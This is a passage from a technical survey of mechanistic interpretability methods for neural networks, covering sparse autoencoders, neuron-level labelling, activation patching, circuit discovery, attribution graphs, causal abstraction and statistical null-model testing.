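Sparse autoencoders leave out a good deal of what the model uses. Researchers can measure this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that this usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported a drop in performance equivalent to about a tenfold reduction in training computation. Bushnaq thinks that many people miss this because papers report the increase in loss on an ordinary scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

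Another failure appeared in a comparison with a null model, the kind of test Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights, then had a language model label the features and scored the labels. Features from the random copies often scored about as well as features from the trained models. Some features of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but the usual average scores could not distinguish them from the others. One likely explanation is that text already consists of sparse combinations of many properties, and random weights preserve much of that structure. A feature that responds to the word "bridge" could therefore score very well without revealing anything the model has learned.

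The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. If two sets of features rebuild the activations about equally well, it is impossible to tell from the activations which set, if either, the model uses. The unshared features may still be useful descriptions, but they are not an inventory of the model's concepts.

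Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features make it easier to detect properties of the input. They compared probes that used these features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where clean features should help most. The feature-based probes did better on some datasets. But when the team chose the best method for each dataset by its validation score, adding feature-based probes to the options did not consistently improve results on test data. Results like these contributed to Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

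### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, the company Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers should not have given up on neurons, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons with GPT-4, so he is criticizing conclusions that he helped to spread.

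When he looked again at the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car have in common. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The V shape explains why the neuron responds to both, but its activity alone still doesn't show whether the network has seen a car.

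Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated features because they rarely occur together.

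The two accounts make different predictions about a network with too few neurons. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Neurons for curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for any continuous curve or closed ring, not by the random mixtures that superposition would suggest. He also trained a network of the same size but more modern design on the same data. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. These results seriously challenge superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, but they do not refute the toy models, which showed only that superposition can happen.

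### Why the percentages are not comparable

Press reports focused on how many neurons have a clear meaning. The 2023 figure comes from OpenAI's labelling project on GPT-2 XL, and *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a new figure for the same model. The highest figure comes from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model.

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
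|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | all 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron poles |
| Test | a short label accounts for over half of the variation in activation | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The 2023 and 2026 studies differ most in their tests. In 2023, GPT-4's label had to predict how the neuron's activation varied, so a neuron with one obvious meaning could fail because its weaker activations followed no simple rule. The 2026 test is a judgement of whether a neuron's responses belong together, and Cammarata admits that the answer depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either its strongly positive or its strongly negative activations, so a neuron with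 a different meaning at each end would count as two clean poles but not as one clean neuron. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classed about 7 per cent as having two related functions and 2 to 4 per cent as not yet understood.

The two GPT-2 XL figures describe the same model but estimate different quantities, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent does not measure progress in understanding. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, since by Hoeffding's inequality a random sample of 500 gives a margin of about six percentage points. Results also depend heavily on how one divides meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) used several language-model agents to sort each neuron's responses into clusters of meaning, and found an average of about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

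### Testing the labels on new text

Predictions about new text are more informative than any of these percentages. Someone who looks hard enough at a set of images can usually find something they share, and testing a description on new examples guards against that. DeepTech reports that, for 200 random neurons, AI agents used the written descriptions to compose new passages that should activate each neuron and similar passages that should not. Among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76 per cent of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, as did 11 per cent of those meant not to.

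In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends mostly on its strongest activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, though Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

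Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since it activates both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, it adds the name "John" to the output.

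### Replies from other researchers

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. That is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because researchers could know what most of a model's neurons respond to and still understand very little about how those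 neurons together produce its behaviour.

Nanda's other objection is that neuron labels can be incomplete. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be correct without revealing the plan.

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, superposition could remain elsewhere in the network. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons add their outputs to vectors of only 1,600 numbers, which carry information from layer to layer. At most 1,600 directions in such a vector can be at right angles to one another. If even a few thousand neurons have distinct meanings, the directions in which they write must overlap, and later layers have to separate them. Elhage and colleagues had noted that superposition can occur in vectors like these, where single entries have no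 special meaning. Researchers who want to read these vectors still need to find the right directions, and neurons offer one set of candidates that does not change with an autoencoder's starting weights.

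## Finding circuits by intervention

A neuron or feature can have an accurate label and still not affect the output, just as a layer can encode a property that the network never uses. Recording activations while the network runs normally doesn't show which parts the output depends on. Suppose two neurons are both active whenever a name occurs twice in a sentence, but later layers use only the first. Their activations predict the output equally well because they always change together. If the neurons are switched off one at a time, the output changes only when the first is off. Such experiments are often impossible in medicine or economics, but anyone with a network's weights can rerun it on the same input with one activation changed.

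### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the contribution of a part of the model. Setting the part's activation to zero is crude because later layers may rely on its usual value. If an activation is always close to 5, setting it to zero changes every later sum that includes it, even though it carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes only what varies from one input to the next.

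Activation patching uses two inputs. The clean input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted input is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the continuation should be "John". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" therefore measures how much more likely the model makes "Mary" than "John".

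Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean input, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", and −1 on the corrupted one. A researcher now runs the corrupted input again, but copies in one attention head's activation from the clean run, and the difference rises to 2. The share of the behaviour that returns is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=75\%.$$

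These percentages need not add up to 100. If the information passes through three heads in a row, restoring any one of them can bring back the whole behaviour, so each head can score 100 per cent. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. The two methods can give different results for the same part.

### The indirect-object circuit

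The standard example of this kind of work is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task it called indirect object identification. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the average logit difference between the right name and the other name was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

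Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's contribution along chosen routes through the network but not others. They found three heads in the last few layers that directly raised the score of "Mary". At the end of the sentence, these "name movers" attended mostly to "Mary" and copied it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended fully to some other name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

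The name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four earlier heads. These attended to the second "John" and passed on the position of the first, which made the name movers attend less to that position. Even earlier heads detected that "John" had occurred before. Together, the heads found the names, discarded the repeated one and output the other.

The full circuit had 26 heads and kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the others. They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. From the circuit, the team worked out that repeating both names could confuse the model. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for an extra mention of John. The team admitted that someone could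 have thought of this trick without the circuit. Their tests of the circuit also left the layers' ordinary neurons in place, although the model could not do the task when they removed all of those in layers after the first.

Wang and colleagues were most surprised that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which did not normally move the name to the output, did so instead. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

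### When either of two parts is enough

The backups are a case of redundancy, the main reason why ablation can miss an important part. Suppose two parts, A and B, can each detect the right name. In one network either part is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, and in another both are needed. Testing A alone gives these results:

| Experiment | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
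|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 3 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 3 | −1 |
| Corrupted run | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 3 | −1 |

In the first network, corrupting A or B alone changes nothing. Someone who noised the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, a problem that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also describes. Denoising finds both parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a circuit like the second network, noising finds every part but denoising finds only the output. Running both experiments is enough for both of these simple cases.

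A part that changes its behaviour when another fails is harder to detect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a small model of this. One part, $x$, carries a signal $u$, a later part, $f$, responds to $x$, and the output is $y=x+f$. In self-repair, $f$ is zero as long as $x=u$ but becomes $u$ if $x$ is ablated (set to zero). In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so the output is always zero. Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ had been producing the output in self-repair and never affected it in erasure.

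Some self-repair happens simply because transformers rescale their activation vectors to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the rest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls ablation an unreliable tool for this kind of reason, but does not conclude that circuit discovery is hopeless. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few parts matter so much more than the others that they stand out even when ablation understates their effect. Mistakes are more likely for parts near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

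Wang and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, which they called completeness. One removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ and compares the average logit differences, $F$:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the difference should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads such as the name movers. But a search for the worst sets found a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit must be missing something. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for missing parts by removing the main parts and then testing the others. In the first network above, corrupting B has no effect while A is intact, but once A is corrupted, corrupting B lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1.

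### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments automatically. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. Working backwards from the output to the input, it replaces the value on each edge with the value from a corrupted run. If the output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand, but this is a weak test if that circuit was incomplete.

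Testing every edge separately takes too much computation for large models. Edge attribution patching therefore estimates all the effects from gradients. If an edge's value is $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of the change on the measured output $L$ is

$$(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Like a gradient heatmap, this can miss the effect of a large change. A later version, EAP-IG, reduces the problem by averaging gradients at points between the two runs, as integrated gradients does.

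Most of these methods average an edge's scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes this for assuming that the model handles every example the same way. If the model used one set of heads for short sentences and another for long ones, the averaged circuit would mix the two.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent, but circuits for different tasks overlapped so much that removing one harmed performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Removing a circuit made of individual neurons mostly harmed performance on its own task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Both kinds of circuit had passed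 the usual test, which is whether removing the circuit harms the behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that traces a single output through features. The method replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. On prompts where an 18-layer test model predicted the next token correctly but not very confidently, the replacement made the same prediction about half the time.

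To study one prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention proportions at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The agreement is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Its purpose is to make the direct effects between features simple to calculate. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to a later feature $t$ is

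$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes between them. The contributions add up to the later feature's input. The complete graph can have millions of edges, so the method keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the sum, others compute its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and later features combine the two results into 95. To test this, the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal values. The model confidently answered 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 instead gave 91, when the same reasoning would predict 92. *On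 the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to other behaviours of the same model.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The original model and the replacement model responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew over later layers. Freezing attention is another limitation, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the circuit for Mary and John, that would hide how the four inhibiting heads steer the name movers away from "John".

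Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for publicly available models. Others have since automated some of the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features, and *ADAG* (2026) writes descriptions of the groups, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to an image generator and tests its graphs by ablating features in the original model, because a graph that describes the replacement model perfectly can still mispredict the original.

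### Testing a proposed algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers instead write down an algorithm first and then test whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm could have one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name.

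The test is an interchange intervention. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is the second person named, so the answer is "Mary". In "Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", the giver is the first person named, so the answer is "Tom". Copying the variable's value from the second sentence into the first makes the algorithm output "John", which neither sentence produces by itself. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold the variable from the run on the second sentence into the run on the first. If the network also outputs "John", it passes the test on this pair.

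Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A score of 90 per cent does not mean that the algorithm accounts for 90 per cent of the network's computation. With two names to choose from, guessing would score 50 per cent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect score does not establish where each variable is located. Locating the variables also requires assigning each one its own separate part of the network.

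Researchers rarely know in advance which activations to swap. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation vector that puts the variable in a few chosen coordinates. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The rotation is a learned model, like a probe, and a more flexible mapping may succeed because of its own capacity.

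### Mappings that fit random networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task if the mapping can be any reversible function. The most important conditions are that every input produces a different activation vector in each layer and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some vector that leads to it. Because the activations then identify the inputs, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and output a vector that makes the network give that answer.

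They then trained such mappings on Pythia language models, using the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy. Small trained models that failed at the task could also match the algorithm, though less well. The proof allows for mappings that memorize, but the experiments used held-out sentences, so memorizing individual sentences cannot explain the scores.

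One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the experiment with the largest model (410 million parameters), linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. A random network therefore makes a good null model here too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But small networks sometimes store variables non-linearly, and linear mappings alone would miss them.

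Requiring the mapping to be linear does not fully prevent false findings either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings more flexible than a rotation can connect unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one task, such a mapping made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. On harder tasks, rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations, so a researcher may have to use a more flexible mapping and check separately for false connections.

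### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked how many of all the candidate explanations for a network pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. On average, each allowed about 536 different readings of its neurons as logical operations. They also started from two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect interchange accuracy.

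The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, although the search covered only the sparser circuits. The numbers fell when the same network was trained on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had fewer unused parts. A language model performs far more tasks, so these counts may not apply to it. Still, a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

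*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in large models. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences do not change it. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, but it does not show how often search methods return them.

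*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The team also drew 100 resampled datasets for each of three tasks and three models, and used each dataset to search for a circuit. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared 56 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 80 per cent.

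The settings mattered even more. In one task, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two sets of options for EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for this task. The reported overlap implies that the circuits shared three edges, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs. Part of the instability may come from circuits that were poor matches for the model. On the task with two names, this model's circuits had error rates of 69 per cent or more. The overlap also counts every edge equally, so the most important edges could be stable while minor ones change.

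Some evidence points to stable mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Gemma 2B that found very similar circuits for matching verbs to subjects in English and Spanish. Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable for some purposes, but the results on specificity count against using circuits for precise control, because removing a circuit of attention heads can damage other tasks as badly as the target task.

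The variance study recommends repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found overlap by more than 80 per cent on average. *Certified Circuits* (2026) builds stability into the search and provides guarantees about how the circuit responds to changes in the set of examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that proves properties of neural networks, so its guarantees cover a continuous range of inputs and patched values, not just those tested. Such a proof makes a circuit more dependable within that range, but a different circuit may satisfy the same guarantee.

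## Testing an explanation as a statistical estimate

Heatmaps, autoencoder features and causal mappings can all look convincing in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) calls such results "dead salmons", after a neuroscience experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested every voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. At a significance level of 0.1 per cent, 16 of the 8,064 voxels showed a significant difference, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

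### False alarms from many tests

With 8,064 tests at that level, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false alarms tend to come in groups, and sixteen is not very surprising. Similarly, 300 tests at the 5 per cent level give about 15 false alarms if there is nothing to find. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about two in ten million.

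The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a result among the 300 passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, but such a strict threshold misses real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/300$, and passes every result up to that rank. The threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value, for example, is about 0.0017.

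When Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction, no voxel in the salmon passed, even after they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent. They later published a full paper under the same title, in which they checked how often their field made such corrections. Of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage*, 74 per cent did, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session did.

They also warned that a correction does not fix exaggerated effects. If a researcher picks the ten neurons out of 10,000 that correlate best with a concept and reports their correlations from the same data, those correlations will be too high on average. Picking the neurons on one half of the data and measuring their correlations on the other half avoids this.

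### Sentiment in a random network

In the interpretability paper's version of the dead salmon experiment, the team used a copy of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's activations over the words of a sentence and calculated the principal components, the weighted sums of activations that vary most from sentence to sentence. They then tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, but the team had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons and did not expect these weak correlations to remain significant if they did.

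A probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing. This result is harder to attribute to chance, because random layers preserve information about words, as in the random copy of ELMo, and words like "awful" are a good guide to sentiment. The probe had found real information about sentiment in the activations, but the network had not learned to represent it.

### The risk of an explanation

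The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a simple model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if one attention head's activation were zero. An interpretability task then has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ of questions, a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $d$ of the error in an answer. If $q(f)$ is the correct answer to question $q$ about network $f$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the risk of the explanation and its estimate from $n$ questions are

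$$L(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[d(q(f),S_e(q))\big],\qquad \hat L(e)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}d(q_j(f),S_e(q_j)).$$

These are the risk and empirical risk of statistical learning theory, with questions in place of labelled cases and $\mathcal E$ as the hypothesis class. Several familiar measures are special cases:

| Measure | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | which label goes with this activation | linear classifiers | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |
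| Circuit faithfulness | what the network outputs for this input | subsets of its connections | difference between the output probabilities |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | what the network outputs after this swap | ways of matching an algorithm's variables to activations | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |

For the two accuracies, the risk is one minus the accuracy. Researchers usually report interchange accuracy as a single number, but it needs a margin of error. If the measured accuracy is 90 per cent on 1,000 swaps that were not used to fit the match, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of about 86 to 94 per cent for the true accuracy. If the answer to a question is an average over inputs, estimating that average from a sample adds further error.

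### Four ways to fail

The paper separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility. One is estimation error, the difference between $\hat L$ and $L$. For instance, a component of the random BERT that correlates with sentiment in 300 sentences will probably not do so in the next 300.

An explanation is misspecified if even the best explanation in its class performs badly. Suppose two neurons are each on half the time, independently, and the task is to tell from their activations whether exactly one is on. The best linear classifier gets three of the four combinations right, so no linear explanation has a risk below 0.25. The paper calls this lowest value the residual risk.

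The measure can also fail to match the claim. The probe on the random BERT correctly estimated how well a linear classifier can read sentiment from the activations, but it would be a mistake to report its accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment, because the probe didn't measure what the network computes.

The remaining problem is non-identifiability, where several explanations have the same, lowest risk. The paper's example is a network in which either of two parts is enough. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, with equal chance here, parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the parts and sets the others to zero. One set of questions concerns only the output on normal runs. A richer set gives equal weight to normal runs and to runs with A forced to 0, A forced to 1, B forced to 0 and B forced to 1. The risks are:

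| Circuit | Normal runs only | Normal and forced runs |
|---|---|---|
| neither part | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

On normal runs, three circuits match the network's output perfectly. Forcing A to 1 makes the network always output 1, but the circuit with only B still copies the input, so it is wrong whenever $X=0$. Tests that include such interventions therefore distinguish the circuit with both parts from the other two.

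More data reduces only estimation error, because it brings $\hat L$ closer to $L$ without changing $L$. After a million examples, the linear classifier would still be wrong a quarter of the time, and the probe's accuracy would still be no evidence that the random BERT computes sentiment. Three circuits would still tie at zero after a million normal runs.

Asking fewer questions cannot break such a tie either. An explanation that is correct on every question in a long list is also correct on every question in a shorter version of it, so cutting the list can add perfect explanations but never remove any. This argument applies only if at least one explanation is perfect. If one explanation is correct only on question 1 and another only on question 2, they tie, and dropping question 2 makes the first one the winner, but only because someone chose to keep question 1.

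Narrowing the class of explanations can also leave only one candidate. The paper recommends this when there is too little evidence to choose among very flexible explanations, as with large probes. When the network has several sufficient mechanisms, the paper recommends asking richer questions instead. It was obvious in the example which parts to force, but in a large network, where a backup may switch on only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

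### Ranking a result among random networks

To check for dead salmons, one can run the same analysis on $B$ randomized networks. Let $T$ be the score of the explanation for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as well. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$. That is also the smallest possible p-value. With 20 random networks it is about 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

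The team applied this test to BERT with 100 random copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, probes on the trained network were significantly better only on the middle layers. The team cautions that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information, much of which comes from the vectors for single words.

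Testing many layers brings back the multiple comparisons problem. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value no higher than about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. A researcher could instead run a single test that compares the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one.

The right null model depends on the question. In a test on the language model Pythia-160M, the team kept the learned word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. Linear probes then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and probes on the output of the random layers reached about 0.38. Probes on the trained network's last layers did significantly better than those on the random layers. This null model isolates what the trained layers add to the word vectors,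 whereas randomizing everything would not have separated the two contributions. Shuffling the labels would only have shown that the activations are related to geography. To test a claim about single neurons, one can rotate the activation vectors at random, which changes every neuron but preserves the information available to a linear probe.

Most of these controls take little compute because they require no retraining. But they are easy to pass, as the paper acknowledges. In the example with two parts, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B would each beat nearly any random network.

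### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already developed tests of this kind for circuits. They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One was the circuit for Mary and John. Another, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The last two are in smaller models. One repeats earlier text, and the other predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

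An ideal circuit should pass three strict tests. For equivalence, it should score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. For independence, the scores of the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, every connection in the circuit should matter. To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant connection, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, removed one connection from each, and recorded the change in score. They then looked for connections in the original circuit whose removal had no greater effect, using a Bonferroni correction for the number tested.

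| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| variable names | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| later years | fail | fail | fail |

The failures on minimality were large. Removing about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20 per cent from the circuit for Mary and John, left each about as faithful as before.

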